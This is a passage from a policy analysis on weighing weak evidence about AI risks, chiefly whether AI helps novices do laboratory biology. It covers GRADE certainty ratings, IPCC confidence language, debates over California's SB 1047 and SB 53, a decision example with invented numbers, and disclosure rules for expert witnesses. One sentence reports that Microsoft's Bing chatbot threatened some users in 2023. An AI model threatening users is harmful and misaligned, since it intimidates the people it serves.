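The table omits the pilot because its procedure was different and its ten participants would not change any rating. The row on growing cells loses one level for imprecision because its interval just includes no difference. The computer-based study loses one level for how it assigned people and another for its small sample. Every rating in the last column is lowered by one more level because the AI has changed.

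GRADE users normally set the overall certainty at the lowest rating given to any critical outcome, so the overall certainty for late 2026 is very low. A briefing could read: "We are very uncertain whether today's AI helps untrained people do laboratory biology. In the largest trial, which used AI from mid-2025, about 5% of people with AI and 7% of people without it finished the main tasks, but the trial was too small to rule out a large difference in either direction."

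*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review published in September, calls the evidence on laboratory tasks mixed. That is a fair summary, but a legislator can't tell from "mixed" whether good studies disagree or whether there are hardly any studies. The table shows that there are hardly any.

### Where careful raters could differ

The largest disagreement would probably be over imprecision. GRADE users judge an interval by whether it includes effects that would change the decision, so the rating depends on how large an effect must be to matter.

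Suppose an official would act only if AI enabled 15 more people in every 100 to finish. METR (2026), in a post by a member of the trial team, gives 15 percentage points as an example of a larger effect that a future trial might find. The Active Site result is an absolute difference of −1.4 points, with an interval from −9.9 to +6.9. The whole interval is below 15 points, so a rater with that threshold would not lower the rating for imprecision. The rater could say with high certainty that mid-2025 AI did not have an effect that large on students like these in eight weeks.

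Now suppose the official worries about a country of millions, where even doubling a very small number of capable people would matter. They should look at the ratio, which could be as high as 2.6, and would rate the same evidence low. Both raters have followed the rules. A third might point out that the absolute difference depends on the time limit. If the trial had run for six months instead of eight weeks, more people in both groups would have finished, and the gap could have been wider.

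Raters could also disagree about the computer-based study. One who considers alternation close enough to random assignment would start at high and take off one level, which gives moderate. Another who considers most of the study observational would start at low and add a level for the large effect, which also gives moderate. The table lists it as low because so few people answered most of the questions. Someone who cares only whether AI helps, not how much, could reasonably rate it higher still, and might not lower the rating for late 2026, since newer models are unlikely to be worse at answering questions.

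A more basic dispute is over what this study is evidence for. If the policy question is about laboratory work, answering questions on a computer is only a stand-in for it, and a rater would lower the certainty of the evidence two levels for indirectness, to very low. Anyone who cites the 4.16 in a debate about weapons without mentioning this has skipped the downgrade.

These disagreements are useful to a committee if the raters write down their reasons. If one expert calls the evidence weak and another calls it reassuring, they can compare their completed tables and see that they disagree about whether the threshold should be 15 points or a doubling, which is a question for legislators as much as for scientists.

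### Does GRADE suit AI?

GRADE's developers built it for drugs and other treatments, which, unlike AI systems, mostly stay the same while researchers study them. According to METR's post, four new frontier models came out while the Active Site trial was running. The trial needed a team of four for more than a year and cost \$1.9 million, and its results appeared six months after the last session. If every rating loses a level for indirectness by the time anyone can use it, the evidence on AI may never get above moderate, and ratings that are always low don't help anyone choose between options.

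GRADE's defenders can reply that a rating applies to a particular time, and that medicine has dealt with interventions that keep changing before. Vaccines for flu and COVID-19 had to keep up with new strains, and reviewers responded with "living" reviews that they updated as trials came in. The METR post proposes something similar for AI, with large trials about every six months to check whether the quicker tests that companies run on each model are still a good guide. Adding another model to a trial is fairly cheap once the participants are in place.

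METR's pilot with two AI models, in which nobody had to work without AI, suggests another way to save time. Medicine has an established method for using such results. If one trial compares drug A with a placebo and another compares drug B with drug A, statisticians can estimate how B compares with the placebo. GRADE users rate down these indirect estimates when the trials differ in important ways. METR's pilot was about software, so biology so far has only one of the two comparisons needed.

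The second difficulty is that most of the evidence on AI and biology consists of scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions for AI models. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR's post. Yet the Active Site trial, which included o3, found no clear benefit for novices in a laboratory.

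Medical researchers call a measure like this a surrogate outcome, and they treat surrogates with caution. In the 1980s doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because patients with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die. In a trial that counted deaths, 63 of the roughly 750 patients given one of two such drugs died, compared with 26 of the roughly 750 given a placebo. GRADE users therefore rate down evidence based on surrogates for indirectness, unless other studies show that changes in the surrogate reliably predict changes in the real outcome.

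Discounting benchmarks arguably means losing the only evidence that keeps up with AI. However, benchmarks may overstate what novices can do, because novices don't know which questions to ask or when an answer is wrong. The trial may equally understate what a determined person could do, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture to ask about, and people may get better at using AI with practice. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest running a few large trials to find out exactly where AI helps, then building benchmarks around those points. Researchers could then check the benchmarks against the next trial. This is how HIV researchers came to trust the amount of virus in the blood as a measure of whether a treatment works.

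Rare catastrophes are harder to grade. Nobody can run a trial in which people try to cause a pandemic, and if the danger is real, waiting for observational data would mean waiting for an attack. The most important row in the GRADE table therefore reads only "no evidence". A busy reader may take "very low certainty" to mean "very low risk".

A GRADE rating describes how much we know, so a very low rating is compatible with a large risk or with none. People who report the rating should say so in the same sentence. GRADE guidance also covers the results of models, and it would apply to an estimate that multiplies together the chances that someone wants to attack, gets the materials, succeeds in the laboratory and releases the result. Raters assess the evidence for each input and the structure of the model. For AI and biology, this would mostly confirm how little we know, but it would also show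 which input has the weakest evidence and therefore which study to fund next. High certainty doesn't always require a trial. Nobody has tested parachutes against no parachute on people jumping from aircraft at altitude, but GRADE users can still reach high certainty when an effect is that large and immediate.

The last complaint is that raters disagree. In 2013 Reem Mustafa and colleagues asked trained people to rate the same 16 outcomes. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, agreement between pairs of raters was about 0.3 when they relied only on general impressions and about 0.7 when they followed GRADE. Two careful people using GRADE will still sometimes give different ratings, though adding a third rater helped.

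Agreement among raters also doesn't show that the ratings are right. In 2015, Gerald Gartlehner and colleagues found that the ratings predicted only slightly better than chance which estimates would hold up as new studies came in. GRADE's defenders can rightly say that its main purpose is to make people show their reasons, but that is a more modest claim than the word "certainty" suggests. An aide should pay more attention to the reasons in the table than to the rating, and ask at least two people to fill in the table separately.

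### The climate panel's way of saying how sure it is

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, faces a problem closer to that of AI, because it has only one planet to study and no comparison group. Under guidance it adopted in 2010, its authors rate the evidence for each finding as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high. They use these ratings to choose a level of confidence on a five-point scale from very low to very high. When they can put a probability on a finding, they use fixed phrases, so that "likely" means at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90% and "virtually certain" at least 99%.

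GRADE raters start from the type of study, while IPCC authors can combine measurements, theory and computer models without ranking any of them lower from the outset. The IPCC approach suits AI research, where trials are scarce. Reviewers using it could, for instance, express high confidence that newer AI models answer more biology questions correctly than older ones did, and low confidence that this helps novices in a laboratory. A committee would learn more from those two statements than from a single rating.

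The weakness of the IPCC's approach is the weight it gives to agreement. Experts can agree and still be wrong, especially about something nobody has tested. Before the Active Site trial, specialists and forecasters predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group would finish. That much agreement on the direction of the effect might have raised confidence under the IPCC's approach, whereas a forecast would not have counted as a study under GRADE.

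Fixed phrases can also mislead readers who don't know the scale. The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues found that people reading IPCC sentences took "very likely" to mean well below 90%, and that printing the numbers beside the words brought their readings closer to the intended meaning. The same is probably true of "low certainty", so a briefing should also give the interval. It could say that about 5% of people finished with AI and 7% without it, and that the true rate with AI could be anywhere from a quarter to more than two and a half times the rate without it.

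## Deciding while the evidence is weak

A committee still has to vote when the evidence is of very low certainty, and leaving the law unchanged is also a decision. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, call this the "evidence dilemma". AI changes quickly, while evidence about its risks takes time to collect. Officials who act early may lock in rules that don't work, and officials who wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations.

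In 2025 several AI companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. They chose a measure they could later remove. Researchers disagree about whether lawmakers should also act on such uncertain evidence.

### How much proof a law should need

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had to decide whether to sign SB 1047. The bill would have barred developers from releasing the largest AI models if there was an unreasonable risk of a catastrophe. Five days before he vetoed it, 17 researchers published a short statement on evidence and AI law.

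In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024) argued that "highly committal policy" should meet a high standard of evidence. They reasoned that scientists still understand little about AI's risks, and that a major law aimed at a poorly understood risk may do more harm than good. They wanted researchers to measure marginal risk, the risk AI adds beyond that of existing tools such as search engines.

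They also asked for more openness from developers, a system for reporting harm after a model's release, and a "blueprint" that matches possible conditions to policy responses. For instance, a legislature might agree to make companies selling synthetic DNA screen every order if a trial showed that AI tripled the share of novices who finish a set of laboratory tasks. People could agree on that response even if they disagree about whether a trial will show such a result.

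Newsom's veto message also asked for rules based on evidence and science. According to Transformer, a publication on AI policy, many of the people who called for such rules in 2024 doubted that AI would ever pose catastrophic risks. For them, "evidence-based" implied that lawmakers should hold off on regulating those risks.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, agree that policy needs evidence, but they argue that the existing evidence is biased, so a high standard of proof leads officials to neglect whatever is hard to study. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users in 2023, the company never published a report on what had gone wrong. Some harms are also easier to measure than others. A slur in a chatbot's answer is easy to spot, but it takes careful work to show that the chatbot describes one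 group slightly less favourably than another. There is no data from a disaster that hasn't happened yet. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, flew nine successful missions before it exploded on the tenth. And many AI researchers work for, or have taken money from, the companies that new rules would affect.

Casper and colleagues also point out that industries have used calls for proof to delay regulation. S. J. Green, who ran research at British American Tobacco and later broke with the company, wrote that demanding scientific proof "is always a formula for inaction and delay". Casper and colleagues print a doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress, which opposed action on smoking without firmer evidence, beside a similarly worded 2024 letter from members of Congress opposing SB 1047.

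The tobacco comparison has a weakness. The doctor was asking for proof that largely existed, since the US Surgeon General had concluded in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer. Such proof does not exist for AI and biological weapons, so asking for it can be reasonable in that case even if it was unreasonable for smoking in 1965. Casper and colleagues give a better example, the ozone layer. Scientists predicted the damage before anyone had detected it, and the prediction led people to look for it. That supports looking harder for AI's harms, but it doesn't show that every predicted harm justifies a law.

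Casper and colleagues' most useful contribution is to distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which limit how they go about it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a required nutrition label is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they say it is a reason to pass a process rule, because process rules produce the missing information. They list 15 such measures, including registering the most advanced models, reporting serious incidents, paying for outside risk assessments and protecting whistleblowers. By their count, the EU had fully adopted nine of the 15 in February 2025, and the United States had fully adopted one.

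They reply to two objections. The first is that 15 duties would burden developers. They answer that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already publicly promised to do the most demanding ones, which is a fair answer for those three but less so for a smaller company that trains a large model. The second objection is that the information will lead to stricter rules. They answer that if it does, it will be because the evidence persuaded lawmakers, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work.

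The line between process and substance is less clear than they suggest, though. One of their measures would let courts compare a developer's safety documents with those of its competitors. If a company lost a lawsuit on that basis, its competitors' precautions would in effect be compulsory, even though no legislature had required them.

Casper and colleagues also accuse five of the 17 signatories of the 2024 statement of leaving out ties to companies, including a senior post at Meta and several start-ups they had co-founded. The group later added a note that some authors had unlisted affiliations, without naming them. The omission is a reason to check the argument but doesn't refute it.

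Since then, the two sides have moved closer. Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025) is an interview with Rishi Bommasani about an article that 20 scholars, including most of the original group, published in *Science*. He says the aim is to speed up the production of evidence and avoid being "paralyzed by the lack of high-quality evidence". He acknowledges that people have used the desire for evidence to block regulation. His proposals, much like those of Casper and colleagues, include more openness about how companies reduce risks, outside testing before release, and legal protection for independent researchers who test models in good faith.

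Researchers still disagree about how much study a process rule needs before it is adopted. Many such rules apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. In 2024 Bommasani and colleagues objected that no solid evidence supported the thresholds then in use, and called for more rigorous studies. Casper and colleagues reply that if the threshold for a registration rule is wrong, some companies will fill in unnecessary forms. They have the better argument about registration, because that mistake does little harm. But a badly chosen threshold for a rule that keeps models off the market could deprive the public of a useful product, so Bommasani and colleagues are more persuasive there.

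### Evidence of harm that hasn't happened

After the veto, Newsom asked three academics to lead a study of how California should regulate the most advanced models. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) count computer simulations, deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave, and comparisons with earlier technologies as evidence, along with observed harm. They point out that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do extensive harm.

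The nuclear example is persuasive because physicists had a well-tested theory of what the weapon would do. No comparable theory explains how chatbots change what attackers achieve, and a simulation built on guesses can't provide one. The choice of historical cases also matters. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues take warnings from the early internet, tobacco and the energy industry, and cite pesticide rules, building codes and seat belts as successes. They caution that history never repeats exactly, and say they aren't attributing the tobacco companies' motives to AI companies. A sceptic would still want to add an early rule that did lasting damage.

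Widening the definition of evidence lets officials consider a danger before anyone is hurt, but they still have to judge how good each piece of evidence is. An aide can rate a simulation's inputs and structure, as GRADE users do.

### Strong advice on weak evidence in medicine

Doctors often have to treat patients before good evidence arrives. Under GRADE, a panel first rates the certainty of the evidence, then separately decides whether to make a strong or a weak recommendation. According to the GRADE handbook, a strong recommendation means that most people in the situation should get the treatment, and that governments can usually adopt the recommendation as policy. A weak one means that most people would want the treatment but many would not, so policymakers need a substantial debate first. The panel bases its decision on the certainty of the evidence, the balance of benefits and harms,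 how much people's preferences vary, and cost.

Low certainty normally leads to a weak recommendation. A panel that is unsure how much good or harm a treatment does can rarely be confident that the good outweighs the harm, as *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* explains. But GRADE's developers recognise five exceptions, which Chong, Sharp and colleagues (2023), in *Strong recommendations from low certainty evidence*, set out:

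| Situation | What the evidence suggests | Strong recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Life-threatening illness | Weak evidence that a treatment helps | For the treatment |
| Uncertain benefit, certain harm | Weak evidence of a modest benefit, good evidence of harm | Against the treatment |
| Two options seem equally good, and one is clearly safer or cheaper | Weak evidence of equal benefit, good evidence that one does less harm | For the safer or cheaper option |
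| Two options are equally good, and one may be riskier | Good evidence of equal benefit, weak evidence that one does harm | Against the riskier option |
| Possible catastrophe | A modest benefit, weak evidence of catastrophic harm | Against the treatment |

MAGICapp's *When to make strong recommendations based upon low or very low confidence* describes such recommendations as suited to situations where a panel would feel little regret if later evidence proved it wrong.

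The World Health Organization (WHO) faced the first situation in 2006, when doctors asked how to treat people infected with H5N1 bird flu. The disease had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it. No trial had tested oseltamivir, an antiviral drug sold as Tamiflu, on H5N1 patients. WHO's panel had only small case series, laboratory and animal studies, and trials in people with seasonal flu. It rated the quality of this evidence very low but still strongly recommended the drug. In *Transparent Development of the WHO Rapid Advice Guidelines*, Schünemann, Hill and colleagues (2007) give the reasons: patients were likely to die, no alternative treatment existed, serious side effects seemed rare, the cost was fairly low, and the drug might work. The panel voted on the decision, with one member abstaining and another preferring a weak recommendation.

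The panel treated some uncertainties differently. Of its 27 recommendations, 15 were strong, and 11 of those were against using something. A careful review doesn't have to take years. The whole process took about three months, including a month spent assembling the team that reviewed the evidence.

The evidence for treating H5N1 with oseltamivir has improved less than one might hope. In *What Is the Optimal Therapy for Patients with H5N1 Influenza?* (2009), White, Webster and colleagues disagreed about treatment, and White argued that the recommended dose was too low. In one randomised trial, 15 of the 17 H5N1 patients died, according to *Oseltamivir Resistance in Human Influenza A(H5N1) and A(H7N9) Infections*. Larger observational studies found that patients who took the drug, especially early, survived more often than those who didn't, but patients treated early may differ in other ways.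 A 2026 review, *From neuraminidase inhibitors to novel mechanisms*, reports that the evidence for using it against H5N1 is still mainly observational. WHO now recommends it only conditionally for severe seasonal flu, according to *Summary of WHO clinical practice guidelines for influenza* (2026).

Twenty years later, WHO's advice may well be right, but nobody has firmly shown that it is. H5N1 outbreaks are small, which makes trials difficult. The strong recommendation may have made them harder still, because few doctors would withhold a drug that WHO tells them to give. An AI safeguard that every company had to adopt at once could be similarly hard to test, because no company would be left for comparison.

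Panels also overuse the exceptions. Chong and colleagues examined eight Irish national guidelines and found that 96 of the 151 strong recommendations rested on evidence of low or very low certainty, or on no studies. None of the guidelines named an exception to justify this. The researchers themselves found an exception that fit at least 55 of the 78 recommendations that had some evidence. Most of the others concerned procedures, such as which organisation should be responsible for a task.

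The recommendation against a technology in the last row of the table applies when the benefit is modest. It fits narrow cases better than AI as a whole, whose benefits in medicine or software may be large. A company might, for example, offer an unrestricted model that answers detailed questions about making viruses more transmissible. If few legitimate users need those answers, and the company can give vetted scientists access another way, a government would lose little by restricting the model even if the danger turned out to be small.

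### A worked decision, with invented numbers

The idea of low regret becomes more precise with some arithmetic. All the numbers here are invented, and they describe no real safeguard.

Suppose an AI-related accident would cost \$10 billion. A safeguard costing \$50 million a year would avert 20% of that loss, or \$2 billion. The safeguard pays for itself if

yearly chance of the accident × \$2 billion > \$50 million

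which means a chance above 2.5% a year.

Some experts put the chance at 0.5% and others at 10%, and the official thinks each estimate is equally likely to be right. If the chance is 0.5%, the safeguard averts an average of \$10 million in harm a year and costs \$50 million, for a loss of \$40 million. If it is 10%, the safeguard averts an average of \$200 million, for a gain of \$150 million. The two results average to a gain of \$55 million a year, so acting now is better than doing nothing.

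If the official could learn the true chance first, they would adopt the safeguard only in the 10% case, gaining \$150 million half the time and nothing the other half, or \$75 million a year on average. That is \$20 million a year more than the \$55 million they can expect from adopting it now, which is a good reason to pay for a study. But if the study takes a year and the official does nothing in the meantime, they give up the \$55 million.

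Suppose the study takes exactly a year and gives the right answer. Over five years, before paying for the study, the average gains are:

| Choice | First year | Each later year | Five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Act now, never study | \$55 million | \$55 million | \$275 million |
| Wait for the study, then decide | 0 | \$75 million | \$300 million |
| Act now, study, then decide | \$55 million | \$75 million | \$355 million |

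Acting while a study is under way is better than waiting for its results. People who ask for evidence still have a point, because waiting is better than acting and never learning whether it worked.

The case for acting now depends on being able to reverse the safeguard. The last row assumes that the official can drop it at no cost if the study shows that it isn't worth having. If it can never be dropped, acting now is worth \$275 million, and waiting is better. If dropping it has a one-off cost, for scrapped equipment or broken contracts, the official pays that cost half the time, so acting now is still better as long as the cost is below \$110 million. A legislator should therefore ask what it would cost to undo the safeguard before asking how sure the scientists are.

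The official can justify acting without believing the alarming estimate, because acting pays on average whenever the 10% figure has more than about a one-in-five chance of being right. The result is just as sensitive to how well the safeguard works. If it averted 5% of the loss instead of 20%, acting would only break even at a 10% chance of an accident and would lose money at 0.5%. People arguing about AI's dangers often don't ask how well a safeguard works, although that is usually easier to test than how dangerous AI is.

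Some critics would reject this exercise. Casper and colleagues quote Arvind Narayanan, who also signed the 2024 statement, and Sayash Kapoor as saying that estimates of the probability of extreme AI risk aren't meaningful, because there is no past data to calibrate them. For a catastrophe that has never happened, the 0.5% and the 10% would indeed be opinions, but the 2.5% comes only from the cost of the safeguard and the loss it would avert. It is what someone would have to believe in order to support the measure, and a committee can argue about that without claiming to know the true figure. Presenting the \$55 million as a finding is the same mistake as quoting a simulation as a measurement.

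### Laws designed for weak evidence

Reporting duties produce evidence while restricting developers very little. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have controlled which models could be released. A year later he signed SB 53, which mostly makes companies disclose what they are doing, as the California report had recommended. Developers of the most advanced models must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, normally within 15 days, and the largest must also publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks.

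Incident reports have limits as evidence. If no reports arrive, there may have been no incidents, or companies may have failed to notice them. Ten reports mean little unless we know how many people used the systems.

**Pilots** allow something new on a small scale for a limited time. Utah's 2024 AI law lets companies apply for temporary relief from particular state rules while they test a product under agreed conditions. Doctronic's system for renewing prescriptions is running under this scheme. The closest medical equivalent is GRADE's option of recommending a treatment only in research. GRADE advises using it when the evidence can't support a decision either way, further research could greatly reduce the uncertainty, and that research would be worth its cost. The panel should also name the research questions and the outcomes to measure. The state learns little from exempting a company if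 the pilot has no comparison group or published result.

**Review dates** require someone to reconsider a rule after it is made. As passed in 2024, the EU's AI Act requires the European Commission to consider every year whether to change its lists of high-risk uses and banned practices, and to evaluate the whole Act by August 2029 and every four years after that. SB 53 requires a state agency to recommend updates each year to the definitions that determine which developers the law covers. Such reviews partly answer the complaint about thresholds, because a poor threshold can be changed later.

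**Expiry clauses**, or sunset clauses, end a rule on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Utah's AI law, which requires some businesses to tell customers when they are talking to a machine, was due to expire in May 2025. Shortly before then, legislators extended it to July 2027 and narrowed the disclosure requirement. The deadline made them revisit a rule they might otherwise have left alone.

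### How provisional rules go wrong

Temporary rules often stay in force after the reasons for them have gone. The US Congress passed the Patriot Act after the attacks of September 2001 and set 16 of its new surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 Congress made 14 of them permanent. By then agencies had built their work around the powers, and members of Congress did not want to be blamed for the next attack.

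France has had a milder version with AI. A 2023 law for the Paris Olympics let the police use software until March 2025 to scan camera footage for events such as crowd surges and abandoned bags, with an independent committee to evaluate the results. The head of the Paris police called for an extension before the committee had reported. The committee then found that the software did well at some tasks, such as spotting people in closed areas, and poorly at others, such as spotting abandoned objects. Parliament voted to extend the experiment anyway. France's constitutional court struck down the extension because it was unrelated to the transport bill that contained it, and the government put another one into its bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics. Nobody had stated beforehand which results would end the experiment, so almost any result could justify continuing it. Supporters could say that mixed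 results justify a longer test.

Rules can also disappear for reasons unrelated to evidence. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required companies to tell the government about their most powerful models and the results of safety tests. President Trump rescinded it in January 2025, less than 15 months later. It takes several years of reports to show a trend, so a reporting requirement is safer in a statute than in an executive order.

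Companies also respond to expiry dates. If a rule will lapse in two years, a company may do the minimum to comply and spend its money lobbying against renewal, and the rule will look less effective than it would have been if companies had expected it to last. Renewal debates also tend to attract the people with the most at stake, who are seldom those collecting the evidence.

Drafters can reduce these problems by requiring a study in the law and specifying who will collect the data, what outcome they will measure, when they must publish the results, and what findings would end or tighten the rule. The publication deadline should be several months before the vote, and the study needs its own budget.

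Lawmakers also have to choose whether a rule lapses if nobody acts, as it does with an expiry clause, or stays in force, as it does with a review date. Lapsing is the better default for a power such as police surveillance, because citizens suffer from mistakes while officials have reasons to keep the power. A review date is usually better for a cheap reporting duty, because letting the duty lapse during a busy legislative session could cut off the data just as a trend was becoming visible.

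## Rules that institutions can adopt

Most checks on a study depend on one aide having time to make them. Institutions can make some of these checks routine by requiring witnesses to disclose their funding and researchers to share their study plans. Legislatures, medical journals and drug regulators have tried many such rules, and people have found ways around nearly all of them.

### What witnesses must disclose

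Anyone who testifies to a US House committee, except on behalf of a government, must file a "Truth in Testimony" form. *Witness Disclosure Requirement* (Ramzanali, 2025), a form filed for a June 2025 hearing, reproduces the current rule. Witnesses must list any federal grants or contracts, and any money from foreign governments, related to the hearing's subject that they or the organisation they represent received in the past 36 months. They must also disclose whether they are a director, officer, adviser or other fiduciary of any organisation with an interest in the subject. The House added this second requirement in January 2021 (Responsible Statecraft, 2021), and the Congressional Research Service's *House Rules Changes Affecting Committee Procedure in the 119th Congress (2025-2026)* (2025) lists no later change to it.

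The rule does not cover payments from companies. A professor whose laboratory is funded by an AI company can truthfully leave the form blank, unless the professor also advises the company or helps run it.

Daniel Gorfine, who testified on AI in finance, entered "Cloud Service Providers-Advisory Board" on his *Truth in Testimony Disclosure Form* (Gorfine, 2025) without naming the providers. On the same type of form, Miller (2025), a company co-founder who testified on AI in the federal government, listed contracts from seven agencies worth about \$3.4 million. Committee members could see exactly how much the Commerce Department had paid, but not which cloud companies Gorfine advised.

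The House Armed Services Committee has gone further. The policy printed on its *Disclosure Form for Witnesses* (2021) also required witnesses to list payments from any organisation, public or private, with a material interest in the subject. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, listed \$55,480 from BAE Systems and \$220,000 from Lockheed Martin since 2018. Because this was the committee's own policy, the chair of a committee that deals with AI could adopt the same requirement without waiting for the House to change its rules.

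Witnesses can avoid listing their employer's funders by testifying in a personal capacity. *How corporate, foreign influence creeps into Congress*, a Responsible Statecraft article about the House Foreign Affairs Committee, found that 90 of 137 think-tank witnesses had done so since 2021. The outlet belongs to the Quincy Institute, which campaigns for a less military foreign policy, but the witnesses' disclosure forms are public and anyone can repeat the count. In 2021 Representative Jim Banks proposed a rule that would have closed part of this gap. The proposal never got out of committee, according to Legilist's *Amending the Rules of the House of Representatives* (2021).

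A clerk may be able to do more than Banks did by inviting witnesses as representatives of their organisations. When the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, was preparing *Foreign Influence at the Witness Table?*, the House Rules Committee told it that the exemption depends on the wording of the invitation. Witnesses invited as individuals need not disclose their employer's funding. Some will object that their think tank takes no institutional positions, but the clerk can still ask them for its list of funders.

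Enforcement is weak. Lying on the form is a crime, but POGO found that witnesses who broke the rule faced no penalty beyond a member's criticism. When POGO looked for forms filed from 2016 to 2018, it found none online for about 77% of non-government witnesses at Armed Services, though the committee said it had received forms it hadn't posted.

Disclosure works best when it prompts readers to check a claim, but the evidence that it helps them is mixed. In a 2012 experiment by Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues, 269 American doctors read summaries of invented drug trials. When the summary named a company as the funder, the odds that doctors were willing to prescribe the drug were about half what they were when it named the National Institutes of Health. The doctors discounted rigorous trials as well as poor ones. In a 2005 experiment, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore paid advisers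 more when other people guessed a higher value for a jar of coins. Advisers who had to disclose this gave more exaggerated advice than those who didn't, and the guessers didn't discount it enough.

Practice elsewhere is looser than in the House:

| Body | Government funding | Company funding |
|---|---|---|
| US House, general rule | Required if related to the subject | Not required, apart from advisory and similar roles |
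| House Armed Services, 2021 form | Required | Required |
| US Senate | No chamber-wide rule | No chamber-wide rule |
| UK House of Commons | No general requirement | No general requirement |
| UK House of Lords | Not required | Not required |

The Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026) details when Senate witnesses must file their statements, normally at least a day ahead, but mentions no duty to disclose funding. The House of Commons' *Guidance for giving written or oral evidence* (2022) warns witnesses that deliberately misleading a committee is a contempt of the House, but doesn't ask them to declare their interests. According to a Lords answer republished by Parallel Parliament, witnesses need not declare money even from countries that the government regards as threats, and committee members are best placed to spot such witnesses and question them. But members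 can't easily do so when the payments haven't been published.

British parliamentary committees can ask witnesses to declare their interests, and a clerk could reuse the wording of a 2007 request. The *Select Committee on Science and Technology Twelfth Report* (2007) records that the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee asked everyone who gave evidence to its inquiry into the abortion law to declare relevant professional interests, including "nil returns" from those who had none. The committee added that this was for information only and would not affect how it considered the evidence.

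### Scientists who work for the legislature

Forms are useful only if somebody reads them, and few members have staff with scientific training. From 1972 the US Congress had an Office of Technology Assessment with more than a hundred scientists, according to CSRL's *Cuts to GAO, Library of Congress*. Congress stopped funding it in 1995. The office had annoyed some members, notably with a 1984 paper that cast doubt on President Reagan's missile defence plans.

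The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, set up a science team in 2019. GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025) reports more than 90 technical consultations for Congress in 2024. No statute protects the team, but a draft bill from July 2026, the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* (2026), would do so. CSRL, a campaign group, had warned that 2,200 GAO jobs were at risk. GAO's budget request for 2027 puts staffing about 365 jobs, or 10.2%, below its late 2024 level.

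One randomised trial supports connecting legislators with researchers. The Research-to-Policy Collaboration, a programme on child and family policy, matched some congressional offices with academics and left others as a comparison group. The matched offices introduced more legislation that referred to research. *Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact*, which comes from the programme's own team, calls the approach "experimentally proven effective". *Preparing public health researchers to interact with state-level legislators*, from a Texas group that adapted the model, repeats the claim based on the same work. The trial measured how often bills mentioned research, not whether that research was sound.

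California's Health Benefits Review Program, based at the University of California, is a better model for AI. It analyses health insurance bills within 60 days of a request. Legislators interviewed for *Perspectives of California Legislators on Institutional Barriers and Facilitators* unanimously rated independent agencies of this kind the most effective and feasible way to improve their use of evidence. A programme with the same deadline could analyse AI bills.

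In-house research staff can leave out important caveats. A congressional briefing from a nonpartisan research service gave the MIT materials paper's 44% figure without a confidence interval or a note on peer review. A simple house rule would have helped by requiring staff to give every study's publication status, funder and confidence interval the first time they cite it.

### Who sits on an expert panel

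Committees often rely on panels to read the studies for them. In *Clinical Practice Guidelines We Can Trust* (2011), the US Institute of Medicine set conflict-of-interest rules for panels that write treatment guidelines. Where possible, members should have no conflicts. If a panel needs experts who have conflicts, they should be a minority, and neither the chair nor a co-chair should have one. Funders should have no role in developing the guideline.

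Jennifer Neuman and colleagues published baseline figures the same year. Of 288 people on 14 American and Canadian panels on diabetes and cholesterol, 52% had financial conflicts of interest. The share was 16% on government-sponsored panels and 69% on the others, which suggests that sponsors can find experts without conflicts if they want them. Of the 73 members who had declared no conflicts, eight had one.

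It is less clear whether conflicts of interest change the advice. A 2020 review by Camilla Hansen Nejstgaard and colleagues found that guidelines whose authors had conflicts of interest were 1.26 times as likely to favour the product as guidelines whose authors had none, with a confidence interval from 0.93 to 1.69. The direction matches Cochrane's results on sponsored trials, but the interval includes 1, which would mean no difference.

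The usual objection to excluding people with conflicts of interest is that they know the most. The American College of Chest Physicians tried a compromise for its 2012 guidelines on blood thinners. It put a methods expert without conflicts in charge of each chapter and kept specialists out of final decisions that their conflicts affected. AI panels could do the same by letting a company engineer explain how a test worked but not vote on what it means.

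AI now has two international panels. One, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, writes the International AI Safety Report. The first full edition, in 2025, had 96 expert contributors, and its advisers included people nominated by 30 countries. Bommasani (2025) writes in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* that the report's writers can cite work that has not passed peer review. They judge sources by originality, impact and openness about methods and limitations. Allowing unreviewed work is sensible because the newest evidence on AI is usually in preprints, but it makes the choice of writers matter more.

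The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity, with no more than two from any one country or employer. They must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest, but the resolution does not limit how many members may have conflicts, whereas the Institute of Medicine did set a limit. The panel must give the UN one summary report a year that is relevant to policy but does not prescribe it. The first was due at a meeting in Geneva in July 2026. Bommasani wrote his paper before the panel existed, but added a note that its function was still unclear and that remarks by President Trump might jeopardize its role.

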